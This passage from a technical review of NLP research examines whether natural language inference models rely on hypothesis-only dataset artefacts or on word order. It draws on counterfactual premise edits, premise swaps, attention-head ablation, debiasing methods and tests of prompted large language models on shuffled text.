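Here *p* is the share of pairs they agreed on, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.78. With three equally common labels, *p*ₑ is one third, so they must have agreed on about 85% of the pairs.

They tested RoBERTa base after ordinary training on SNLI. It had scored 91% on the normal test set. Its accuracy on the edited pairs (in %) was:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
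|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%. A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its old answers, so any that had been right would now be wrong. RoBERTa therefore relies heavily on the premise, even though its training data contained all the usual artefacts.

Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Perhaps the cues for the neutral label are hard to override. Neutral hypotheses also tend to add details, which an edited premise may support only indirectly. A general reluctance to predict entailment can't be the reason, since the model was right on 90% of the changes from contradiction to entailment.

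The 73% is still about 12 points below the level at which the two researchers agreed with each other. Reliance on cues in the hypothesis may explain part of that difference.

They also edited 300 examples of a related task, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis either more or less likely. RoBERTa got 75% of these right in one direction and 76% in the other.

The fastText model that saw both sentences scored 16% on the edited SNLI pairs. The score is low partly because the model's correct answers helped select the examples, but it still suggests that crude word lists can't solve them. A better model could solve many of them without word order. In the ox example, the words "Sahara" and "desert" already point to the right answer. The edits show that RoBERTa responds to the premise, but not whether it responds to the premise's word order.

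### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got a less favourable result from an automatic version of this test. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. A hypothesis is nearly always neutral towards a premise about something else, so they looked at examples that the model had first labelled as entailment or contradiction and counted how often its answer changed:

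attentiveness = predictions that change after the swap / examples first labelled entailment or contradiction

They could have deleted the premise instead, but a model might then react to the unusual input and not to the missing evidence.

Elazar and colleagues checked 50 of the new MNLI pairs by hand, and the model's old label was wrong for all of them. In the same kind of check on SNLI, only 70% of the new pairs were neutral, because photo captions often mention the same kinds of people, and readers take "a man" in both sentences to be the same man. The researchers therefore left SNLI out.

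On MNLI, attentiveness ranged from 46.9% to 81.8% across twelve models, with BERT base at 74.6% and RoBERTa base at 73.4%. RoBERTa base therefore kept its answer for about 27% of the examples, even though the new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. On RTE, every model that had learned the task scored between 97% and 100%.

Hypothesis cues may well explain the difference, since they are stronger in MNLI. The best hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 26 points on MNLI and by 10.5 points on RTE. But the comparison is uneven because RTE has only two labels. A model that mistakes an unrelated pair for a contradiction loses points on MNLI but not on RTE, where both count as "non-entailment".

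The effect could be large. If half of the MNLI examples in the test were originally contradictions, and RoBERTa never kept an entailment label, it would have kept the contradiction label for about 53% of the contradictions. That would fit the strong cues for this label, such as "never" and "nothing". But the number of labels is probably not the whole explanation, because models were also mostly attentive on datasets with generally weak cues, including WANLI, which has the same three labels as MNLI.

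Models don't always rely on strong cues in their training data. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models given only part of the input beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points. Yet when Elazar and colleagues swapped part of the input, models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises contain a reason to choose a different label, while a random premise contains nothing relevant. RoBERTa seems to rely on the hypothesis when the premise is irrelevant, and to let a relevant premise override the hypothesis in most cases. A scrambled premise still contains its relevant words, so it is closer to Srikanth and Rudinger's premises than to a random one.

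Elazar and colleagues then added pairs with random premises, labeled "neutral", to the MNLI training data. The attentiveness of T5 large, another pretrained model, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on normal examples stayed at 89.3%. Its earlier tendency to keep the same label when given an unrelated premise had evidently not improved that accuracy.

This doesn't prove that the model stopped using the cues. It may have learned to answer "neutral" when the two sentences are on different topics. It could still use the word "never" as a cue when they share a topic, as they do in nearly all of the normal data. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could also pass their test by relying on word overlap, because two random sentences rarely share many words.

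### Important words and matching words

Other researchers have tried to identify the parts of the input that a prediction depends on. Pham and colleagues used LIME, a method that makes many copies of an input with random words masked and records the model's confidence in its original answer. The score of a word is roughly

importance ≈ average confidence with the word present − average confidence with the word masked

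Pham and colleagues compared these scores before and after shuffling, using RoBERTa base and 100 examples from each of six GLUE tasks. On QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2, the average size of the scores changed by only about 0.008. It fell by 0.036 on CoLA, the grammar task, and by 0.019 on RTE. They conclude that on most tasks, a word contributes about the same whatever surrounds it. But RTE, one of the two exceptions, is the task most like MNLI.

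The other results are also less conclusive than they look. Pham and colleagues used only examples the model labelled correctly in all five random shuffles, which favours examples where context matters little. The average size of the scores could stay the same even if importance moved from one word to another. Masking a word also produces odd text, so a change in confidence may not reflect the missing word alone.

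Even a perfect measure of a word's importance wouldn't show whether the word is a spurious cue. In the film reviews of SST-2, whenever the most important word was positive according to a sentiment dictionary, the review was positive too. The model depended on a single word, such as "thrilling", that a person would also use to judge the review.

Pham and colleagues also examined RoBERTa base's 144 attention heads, each of which calculates how much every token should draw on every other token. On QNLI, they found 15 heads that gave their highest weights to similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever those words appeared. Three of these heads did 87% of the matching. The same three did 89% of it in a model fine-tuned on RTE, and most of it on QQP and MRPC, so this ability probably comes from pretraining rather than from the artefacts of any one dataset.

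A high attention weight on a word doesn't prove that the model's prediction depends on that word, and Kavumba and colleagues note that researchers have raised many doubts about using attention weights as explanations. They paired the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president" with two premises, "The president was advised by the doctor" and "The president advised the doctor", and compared the weights. The weights hardly differed, and the model predicted entailment both times. The second prediction is wrong, and that error is better evidence than the weights that the model ignored who advised whom.

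Disabling heads is a stronger test because it changes the model. Pham and colleagues did this to RoBERTa and tested it on 5,000 QNLI examples it had labelled correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 97.0% with 15 random heads disabled, and to 75.5% with the 15 matching heads disabled. Guessing would give 50%, so disabling the matching heads removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

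The matching heads seem to help the model most in noticing that something in the question is missing from the passage. Without them, the model still accepted about 91% of the passages that answer the question. Its accuracy was 77.9% on a sample with equal numbers of passages that do and don't answer the question, so it correctly rejected only about 65% of those that don't. One would not expect these errors from a rule that shared words mean "yes". Checking whether something is missing doesn't require word order, and a careful reader would do it too.

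### Training a model without the cue

If a model relies on a cue, one can also try to train the cue out of it and see what changes. A common method is product-of-experts training, which Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, describe along with two alternatives. Applied to hypothesis cues, it works as follows:

1. A bias model learns to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It gives each label *y* a probability *b*(*y*).
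2. The main model receives both sentences and gives each label a probability *m*(*y*).
3. The training program multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*(*y*) = *b*(*y*) × *m*(*y*) / Σ *b*(*y*′) × *m*(*y*′)

4. It calculates the loss from the combined probability of the correct label, −log *p*(correct label), and adjusts only the main model to reduce it.
5. At test time, the main model answers without the bias model.

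Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each. The main model still gives each label a probability of one third. If the correct label is contradiction, the combined probability is already 90% and the loss is 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so the main model has little left to learn from this example. If the correct label is entailment, the combined probability is only 5% and the loss is 3.0. The main model would have to give entailment about 99% to bring the combined probability up to 90%.

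Training therefore concentrates on examples where the hypothesis cue is wrong or missing. When the bias model gives every label the same probability, it drops out of the formula and the example has its usual weight.

Ravichander and colleagues tested what models learn instead. They built datasets with two labels and planted two cues in each. The first was a particular word. In a task about synonyms and antonyms, for example, they replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailed pairs and with "love" in some non-entailed pairs. The second cue was whether a phrase added to both sentences had the same wording in each. They trained BERT not to rely on the first cue and treated the second as one nobody had noticed.

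In the table, reliance is the share of predictions that match the label the cue points to, so 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance. The last two columns show accuracy on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Targeted cue, before | Targeted cue, after | Hidden cue, before | Hidden cue, after | Accuracy, before (%) | Accuracy, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
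| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

Product-of-experts training removed reliance on the targeted cue in all three tasks but increased reliance on the hidden cue. Accuracy improved a little on the first task, fell on the second and stayed at chance on the third. When Ravichander and colleagues left out the hidden cue, accuracy on the pronoun task still reached only 52.8%, so removing shortcuts doesn't enable a model to learn a task that is too hard for it.

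These datasets are artificial and have only two cues, so the size of the effect in MNLI could be quite different. But its direction matters for scrambled text because the hidden cue was a kind of word overlap, and shuffling words doesn't change their overlap. An NLI model that stopped relying on giveaway words could start to rely more on overlap, and its answers to scrambled sentences might hardly change.

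### Removing hypothesis cues from real datasets

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, used a different method on real data. Instead of the probability of the label, they set out to maximise the probability of the premise, given the label and the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(premise | label, hypothesis) = *p*(label | premise, hypothesis) × *p*(premise | hypothesis) / *p*(label | hypothesis)

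A cue in the hypothesis makes the label easier to predict with or without the premise. It raises the first factor and the denominator together, so it gives the model no advantage. Belinkov and colleagues treat the middle factor as constant, which leaves

log *p*(label | premise, hypothesis) − α log *p*(label | hypothesis)

where α controls how strongly training penalises hypothesis cues. The second term comes from an extra classifier that sees only the main model's representation of the hypothesis. This classifier learns to predict the label, while training pushes the representation in the opposite direction, to make the classifier fail.

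They first tried this on a toy task in which each sentence is the letter "a" or "b", and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters are the same. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis had a "c" added. A normally trained model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. With strong enough settings, their method raised accuracy to 100%.

The gains on real data were much smaller. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on twelve other test sets, including the Hard part of SNLI. The new method beat normal training on nine of them, but by less than 2 points on eight of those. On SNLI itself, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.1 points from 84.2%, so InferSent relied little on what the method removed. The method may not have removed everything, though, and they warn that complete removal is difficult.

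Accuracy on the Hard part of SNLI also fell, by 1.75 points, and by 4.2 points with stronger settings. If hypothesis cues caused most of the errors there, accuracy should have risen. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the Hard examples may still contain artefacts. Another possible reason is that the method hides useful information. For example, "sleeping" helps predict the label without the premise, so the model would learn to represent that word less clearly, even though it needs the word to compare the hypothesis with the premise.

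A more recent result looks similar but is weaker evidence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that a small ELECTRA model scored 89.30% on SNLI before debiasing and 89.10% after. The share of examples on which it agreed with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The method gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only classifier is confident and, despite the paper's title, does not multiply probabilities.

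Agreement with such a classifier is also a poor measure of reliance, because a model that was always right would agree with it whenever the classifier was right. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another, both well below the roughly 70% that other researchers got on SNLI. If 45.8% is correct, even a perfect model would agree with the classifier 45.8% of the time. The paper's example weights also don't follow from its formula.

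### Are debiased models more sensitive to scrambling?

Debiasing could provide a decisive test of the spurious-correlation explanation. If models keep their answers on scrambled text because of artefacts, debiased models should change their answers more often. If they keep them because the words are good evidence, debiasing should make little difference. None of the three debiasing studies includes this test, and I found no other published example, though one may exist. It would take less work to shuffle the words in the Easy and Hard examples and compare how many predictions stay the same in each group.

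Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran something like the reverse experiment when they trained models to reject scrambled text. We can learn little about hypothesis cues from their results on HANS, but a result on SWAG connects such cues with insensitivity to word order. In SWAG, a model reads a sentence and chooses the most likely of four continuations.

After this training, the model still chose continuations about as well as before when the researchers shuffled the first sentence. When they shuffled the continuations instead, its accuracy fell almost to chance, as they had intended. They then found that a model trained on SWAG can choose the right continuation 60% of the time without seeing the first sentence, compared with 25% for guessing.

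In this case, cues in one part of the input explain well why the model is insensitive to word order in the other part, since shuffling a sentence that the model barely uses should have little effect on its predictions. Such cues could also explain why NLI models tolerate shuffled premises, but only to the extent that the models ignore the premise. The rewritten premises and the Hard examples suggest that models usually don't ignore it.

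## Large language models that answer from a prompt

Almost all the models discussed so far learned the task from thousands of NLI examples, so they could also have learned the datasets' artefacts. A large language model can instead answer from a prompt containing the two sentences and a question, such as whether the first entails the second. If it also succeeds on scrambled pairs, artefacts learned in fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

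The weak point in this reasoning is that a prompted model may have seen SNLI and MNLI, which have been public for years, during pretraining or instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is a later stage of training that teaches models to follow requests.

### Shuffled MNLI pairs

The most direct test is in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight models MNLI and ANLI pairs with words shuffled or removed. They ran four open models themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3 without instruction tuning. They accessed Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.7 and the 2024 model GPT-4o through an online service. All except Grok answered without reasoning first.

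Damaged text made many of these models favour one label. When the nouns were missing, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI pairs, up from 63% on normal text. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, then chose the label with the highest result. The corrected accuracy measures how well the model can still tell the labels apart, but a user would see the uncorrected accuracy, which is lower.

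The table shows what percentage of its above-chance accuracy each model kept on altered text. It covers the six models with corrected results for shuffled text.

| Model | MNLI, words shuffled | MNLI, groups of three words shuffled | MNLI, hypothesis only | ANLI, words shuffled | ANLI, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 69 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 52 | 72 | 39 | 2 | 30 |
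| OLMo 3 7B | 52 | 70 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32 | 50 | 17 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 64 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42 | 55 | 29 | 21 | 33 |

OLMo 3 32B has a corrected accuracy of about 91% on normal MNLI pairs, so its accuracy on shuffled pairs is roughly

33.3 + 0.52 × (90.8 − 33.3) ≈ 63%

That is close to the 65.5% that BERT scored on shuffled pairs after fine-tuning on MNLI in Whitammer and colleagues' experiment. A model can evidently do about as well on scrambled text without being fine-tuned for the task. But scrambling also removes almost half of OLMo's advantage over guessing, so its accuracy depends considerably on word order.

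All six models retain much less on ANLI, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute to its weaker shortcuts. That is probably part of the reason, but many ANLI premises are also whole passages, and shuffling a passage scatters related words much more widely than shuffling a sentence.

### Whether the datasets are in the training data

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that the instruction-tuning data of OLMo-2-7B included e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check the training data.

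Finding a dataset's text in a model's training data doesn't show that the overlap raised the model's score. *Lost in Inference* measured the effect by finding eight-token sequences that test examples shared with the pretraining data, then comparing accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the examples that had little or no overlap. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI overlapped, but this didn't inflate the scores of two Llama-style models trained for the study. The paper suggests that the overlap comes from the premises, which were taken from public sources. The larger model had learned the tasks, but the smaller one was no better than chance on SNLI and MNLI, so its result means little.

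Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the models they tested, for 13-word sequences. They found 21% of the sampled MNLI premises, but only 18 of the 448 hypotheses with at least 13 words. They also compared pairs whose premises were in the data with pairs whose premises weren't. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference in how much damaged text lowered accuracy. The drop was larger for pairs with premises in the data in some of those seven, and smaller in others.

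This is good evidence that the models didn't succeed by recognising test examples, although the searches would miss reworded copies. It is weaker evidence about whether the models used artefacts, because the searches covered only the evaluation examples, and a model could have learned from the MNLI training set that "never" often goes with contradiction.

The same limitation applies to the study's 368 new pairs, whose premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and others with instructions to avoid known cues such as negation in contradictions. No model could have memorised these pairs, but a model that had learned MNLI's patterns elsewhere could still apply them.

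The results reported for these pairs come from removing words, not shuffling them. With nouns removed, the eight models retained 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the pairs written to avoid cues. When only nouns and verbs remained, the seven models tested did better on the pairs written to avoid cues (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%). The researchers conclude that the models use function words such as "not" as shortcuts.

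The results suggest that function words carry much of the evidence in MNLI-style pairs, but that evidence need not be spurious. Suppose the premise is "The mayor opened the bridge" and the hypothesis is "The mayor did not open the bridge". Without nouns, the pair becomes "The opened the" and "The did not open the", and a reader can still see the contradiction. If the hypothesis is instead "The governor opened the bridge", removing the nouns makes the two sentences identical. So even a model that carefully compared both sentences would do better on the pair with the negation once the nouns are gone.

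The MNLI-style pairs may also exaggerate the cues, as hypotheses written by language models often do. Without seeing the premise, a simple classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses correctly labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs, compared with 54.3% of the pairs in MNLI itself.

### What the hypothesis contributes

With the premise removed, OLMo 3 32B retains 39% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, which gives an accuracy of about 56%. That is slightly higher than the 53.9% fastText achieved after training on MNLI hypotheses. OLMo may have learned the cues from MNLI text in its training data. It may also associate a word like "not" with the answer "contradiction", which it could do without having seen the dataset.

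Models use more of these cues after fine-tuning. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), the 11-billion-parameter model T5-XXL reached 64.2% on MNLI after training on hypotheses alone. This is higher than RoBERTa large's roughly 60%, but about 17 points below what RoBERTa reached from the shuffled words of both sentences.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared how much shuffling hurt performance on Easy and Hard MNLI examples, which they separated with their own simple hypothesis-only classifier. When the text was shuffled, OLMo 3 32B lost 10.2 fewer points on the Easy examples than on the Hard ones, and the smaller OLMo lost 6.7 fewer. The other two open models also lost less on the Easy examples, but the commercial models showed no reliable difference.

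The size of the two losses follows from the other figures. OLMo 3 32B loses about 28 points overall when the words are shuffled, and 54.3% of the examples are Easy. With a difference of 10.2 points between the groups, it must lose about 23 points on the Easy examples and 33 on the Hard ones:

Easy: 93.6 − 23 ≈ 71%

Hard: 87.4 − 33 ≈ 54%

Hypothesis cues could explain much of the gap between 71% on the Easy examples and 54% on the Hard ones, though the Easy examples may also be easier for other reasons. The cues don't explain the 54% well, because they mostly mislead the model on Hard examples. OLMo seems to rely a good deal on comparing the shuffled sentences.

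### Familiar statements and common words

A prompted model can also ignore the premise and answer "entailment" from memory because it recognises the hypothesis as a true statement. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the bias's effect to that of hypothesis-only cues, but traces the bias to pretraining rather than to artefacts of an NLI dataset.

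McKenna and colleagues tested three older models, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset that pairs short statements about the same two things, such as "Geysers are common to New Zealand" and "Geysers are found in New Zealand". First they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, so that the premise almost never entailed the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

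The models still answered "entailment" for some of these pairs, and did so about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). A hand check found that about a tenth of the altered pairs were real entailments, too few to explain the difference.

The researchers also split the original pairs by whether this bias would lead to the right answer. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the pairs where it would and 10.8 on the rest. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. Replacing the names with placeholders such as "location X" narrowed PaLM's gap to less than 12 points, so the names must have helped it recall the facts.

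The second bias in the study is a tendency to answer "entailment" when the premise's wording is rarer than the hypothesis's. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so an entailment often goes from a rarer expression to a more common one, as from "sprint" to "run". When the study replaced names with placeholders and used random premises, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often if the premise had the rarer wording. The difference in rarity is a sensible clue to which expression is more general, but it can't show that the two are related.

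McKenna and colleagues didn't shuffle any sentences, but names and rare words survive shuffling, so either bias could in principle help a model answer from scrambled text. Memory is unlikely to help much with SNLI, because training text doesn't reveal whether an unnamed man in a photo is asleep. It may matter more for ANLI, where many premises come from Wikipedia. Given only the hypothesis, GPT-4o retains 37% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI, even though ANLI has weaker hypothesis cues.

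Knowledge can have this effect on other tasks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked five models yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection whose questions contain no cue that a simple classifier could use. The models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages meant to supply the answers.

On ANLI, however, most of the models did better with the intact hypothesis alone than with both sentences shuffled. For OLMo 3 32B, the figures are 30% with the hypothesis alone and 2% with both shuffled. Either the shuffled premise interferes with the model's predictions, or what the model uses in the hypothesis depends on word order. In both cases, familiar words in isolation help the model little.

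### Restoring the sentence or answering from its words

A strong language model might succeed on scrambled text by putting the words back in order before interpreting them, which BERT seems to do only to a small extent. It might also answer directly from the words that matter, and only then could its success depend on isolated cues.

People sometimes take GPT-4's skill with scrambled letters as evidence of restoration. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside each word and left the words in place, turning "Jon Rahm won the" into "oJn amRh wno het". They used news items from March to August 2023 to reduce the chance that a model had memorised the text. When they asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences, it cut the number of single-letter edits needed to recover the original by over 95%.

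Models also answered questions about the scrambled text. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on a scale where 0% means a model did no better than with random letters in place of the words, and 100% means it did as well as with normal text. On a set of mathematical word problems, scrambling the letters of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Scrambling the letters within words is almost the reverse of shuffling the words. A model can't use "never" as a cue until it has recognised the word in "vneer", so GPT-4 must have restored at least some of the words in some form. But the words were still in order, which would have helped, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could restore a lost word order.

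Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, tested whether the same models, LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5, could both answer questions from shuffled text and restore its word order. The science questions required the models to combine two supplied facts. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 90% with the facts and 55% without them, and shuffling the words within each fact made little difference. But when asked to put the shuffled words back in order, LLaMA 2 succeeded only 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, mostly on short sentences.

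These models probably answered from the words without rebuilding the facts. Supporting this, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by 15 points when the words in the facts that matched the answer were removed. The failure to restore the order is weaker evidence than it looks. A model may fail at such an unusual request because it doesn't follow the instruction well, as Cao and colleagues point out about their own task. It might also recover enough of the structure to answer a question without being able to write out the sentence.

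*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) favours the restoration explanation. It finds that a model's internal representations of a jumbled text and its normal version become more alike as the model processes the question that follows. It interprets this as the model gradually inferring how the keywords belong together. But the same question follows both versions, which alone could make the representations more similar.

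More recent models can also extract answers from disordered text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words in written-out solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and gave the results to models. Accuracy was between 62% and 90%, but fell below 3% when random words replaced the originals. The words therefore matter far more than their order for this task. However, a worked solution often states its answer, and finding that answer is much easier than deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

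The six models lose between 48% and 68% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI when the words are shuffled, so they don't fully restore the original order for every pair. Keeping neighbouring words together in groups of three raises the share they retain by 13 to 23 percentage points, so they don't always rely on isolated words alone either. When they answer immediately, they must therefore do something between the two, or restore the order for some pairs and use only isolated words for the rest.

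A model that reasons before answering could first write the scrambled words in a likely order, as IBIS did for BERT. Grok 4.7 is the only such model in the study. Without nouns, it retained 43% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap between the tasks than for the other models. However, these results are uncorrected and come from 400 examples per task, and removing words doesn't test whether a model can reorder scrambled text.

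The prompts in these NLI tests offered only the three usual labels, so the models couldn't reject a scrambled sentence. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) tested a related ability by having models choose the acceptable sentence from a pair. The best method slightly outperformed people overall, but accuracy was much lower when the two sentences differed only in word order, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" The grammatical errors in such pairs are subtle, so the same models might still easily recognise a randomly scrambled sentence.

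### When the order carries the spurious cue

Some spurious correlations depend on word order, so shuffling would remove them. Shaib and colleagues studied one kind, in which a sentence pattern becomes associated with a subject area. They defined a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adverb.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own pattern. Sentences linking a place to its country, for example, said that the first "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. The wording was neutral, so it didn't reveal what kind of fact was involved. They then tested the models on the same facts with different wording, using either the usual pattern or one from another subject area. The results for the 13-billion-parameter version were:

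| Wording | Usual pattern (%) | Another area's pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same kinds | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

The model often failed to complete a fact it could otherwise complete when the sentence followed a pattern typical of another subject area. It also gave the usual answer when antonyms had changed the sentence's meaning. But accuracy collapsed when random words filled the pattern, so the model seems to need both a familiar structure and words that make some sense in it.

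The evidence from real NLI data is much weaker. Shaib and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions that accompany e-SNLI examples. When they substituted synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 61% with instructions similar to those under which it had answered correctly, and 46% with the others. Some drop is almost inevitable, because the researchers sorted the instructions by whether the model had succeeded with them. GPT-4o showed a similar drop, but the researchers call that result speculative because they can't confirm that it trained on these data.

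The experiment with Wikipedia facts still shows a limit of shuffling as a test for spurious correlations. If a model relied on a sentence pattern like these, shuffling the words would break the pattern and probably change the answer. The model would then appear to use word order as a careful reader does, although it was relying on an accidental pattern in its training data.
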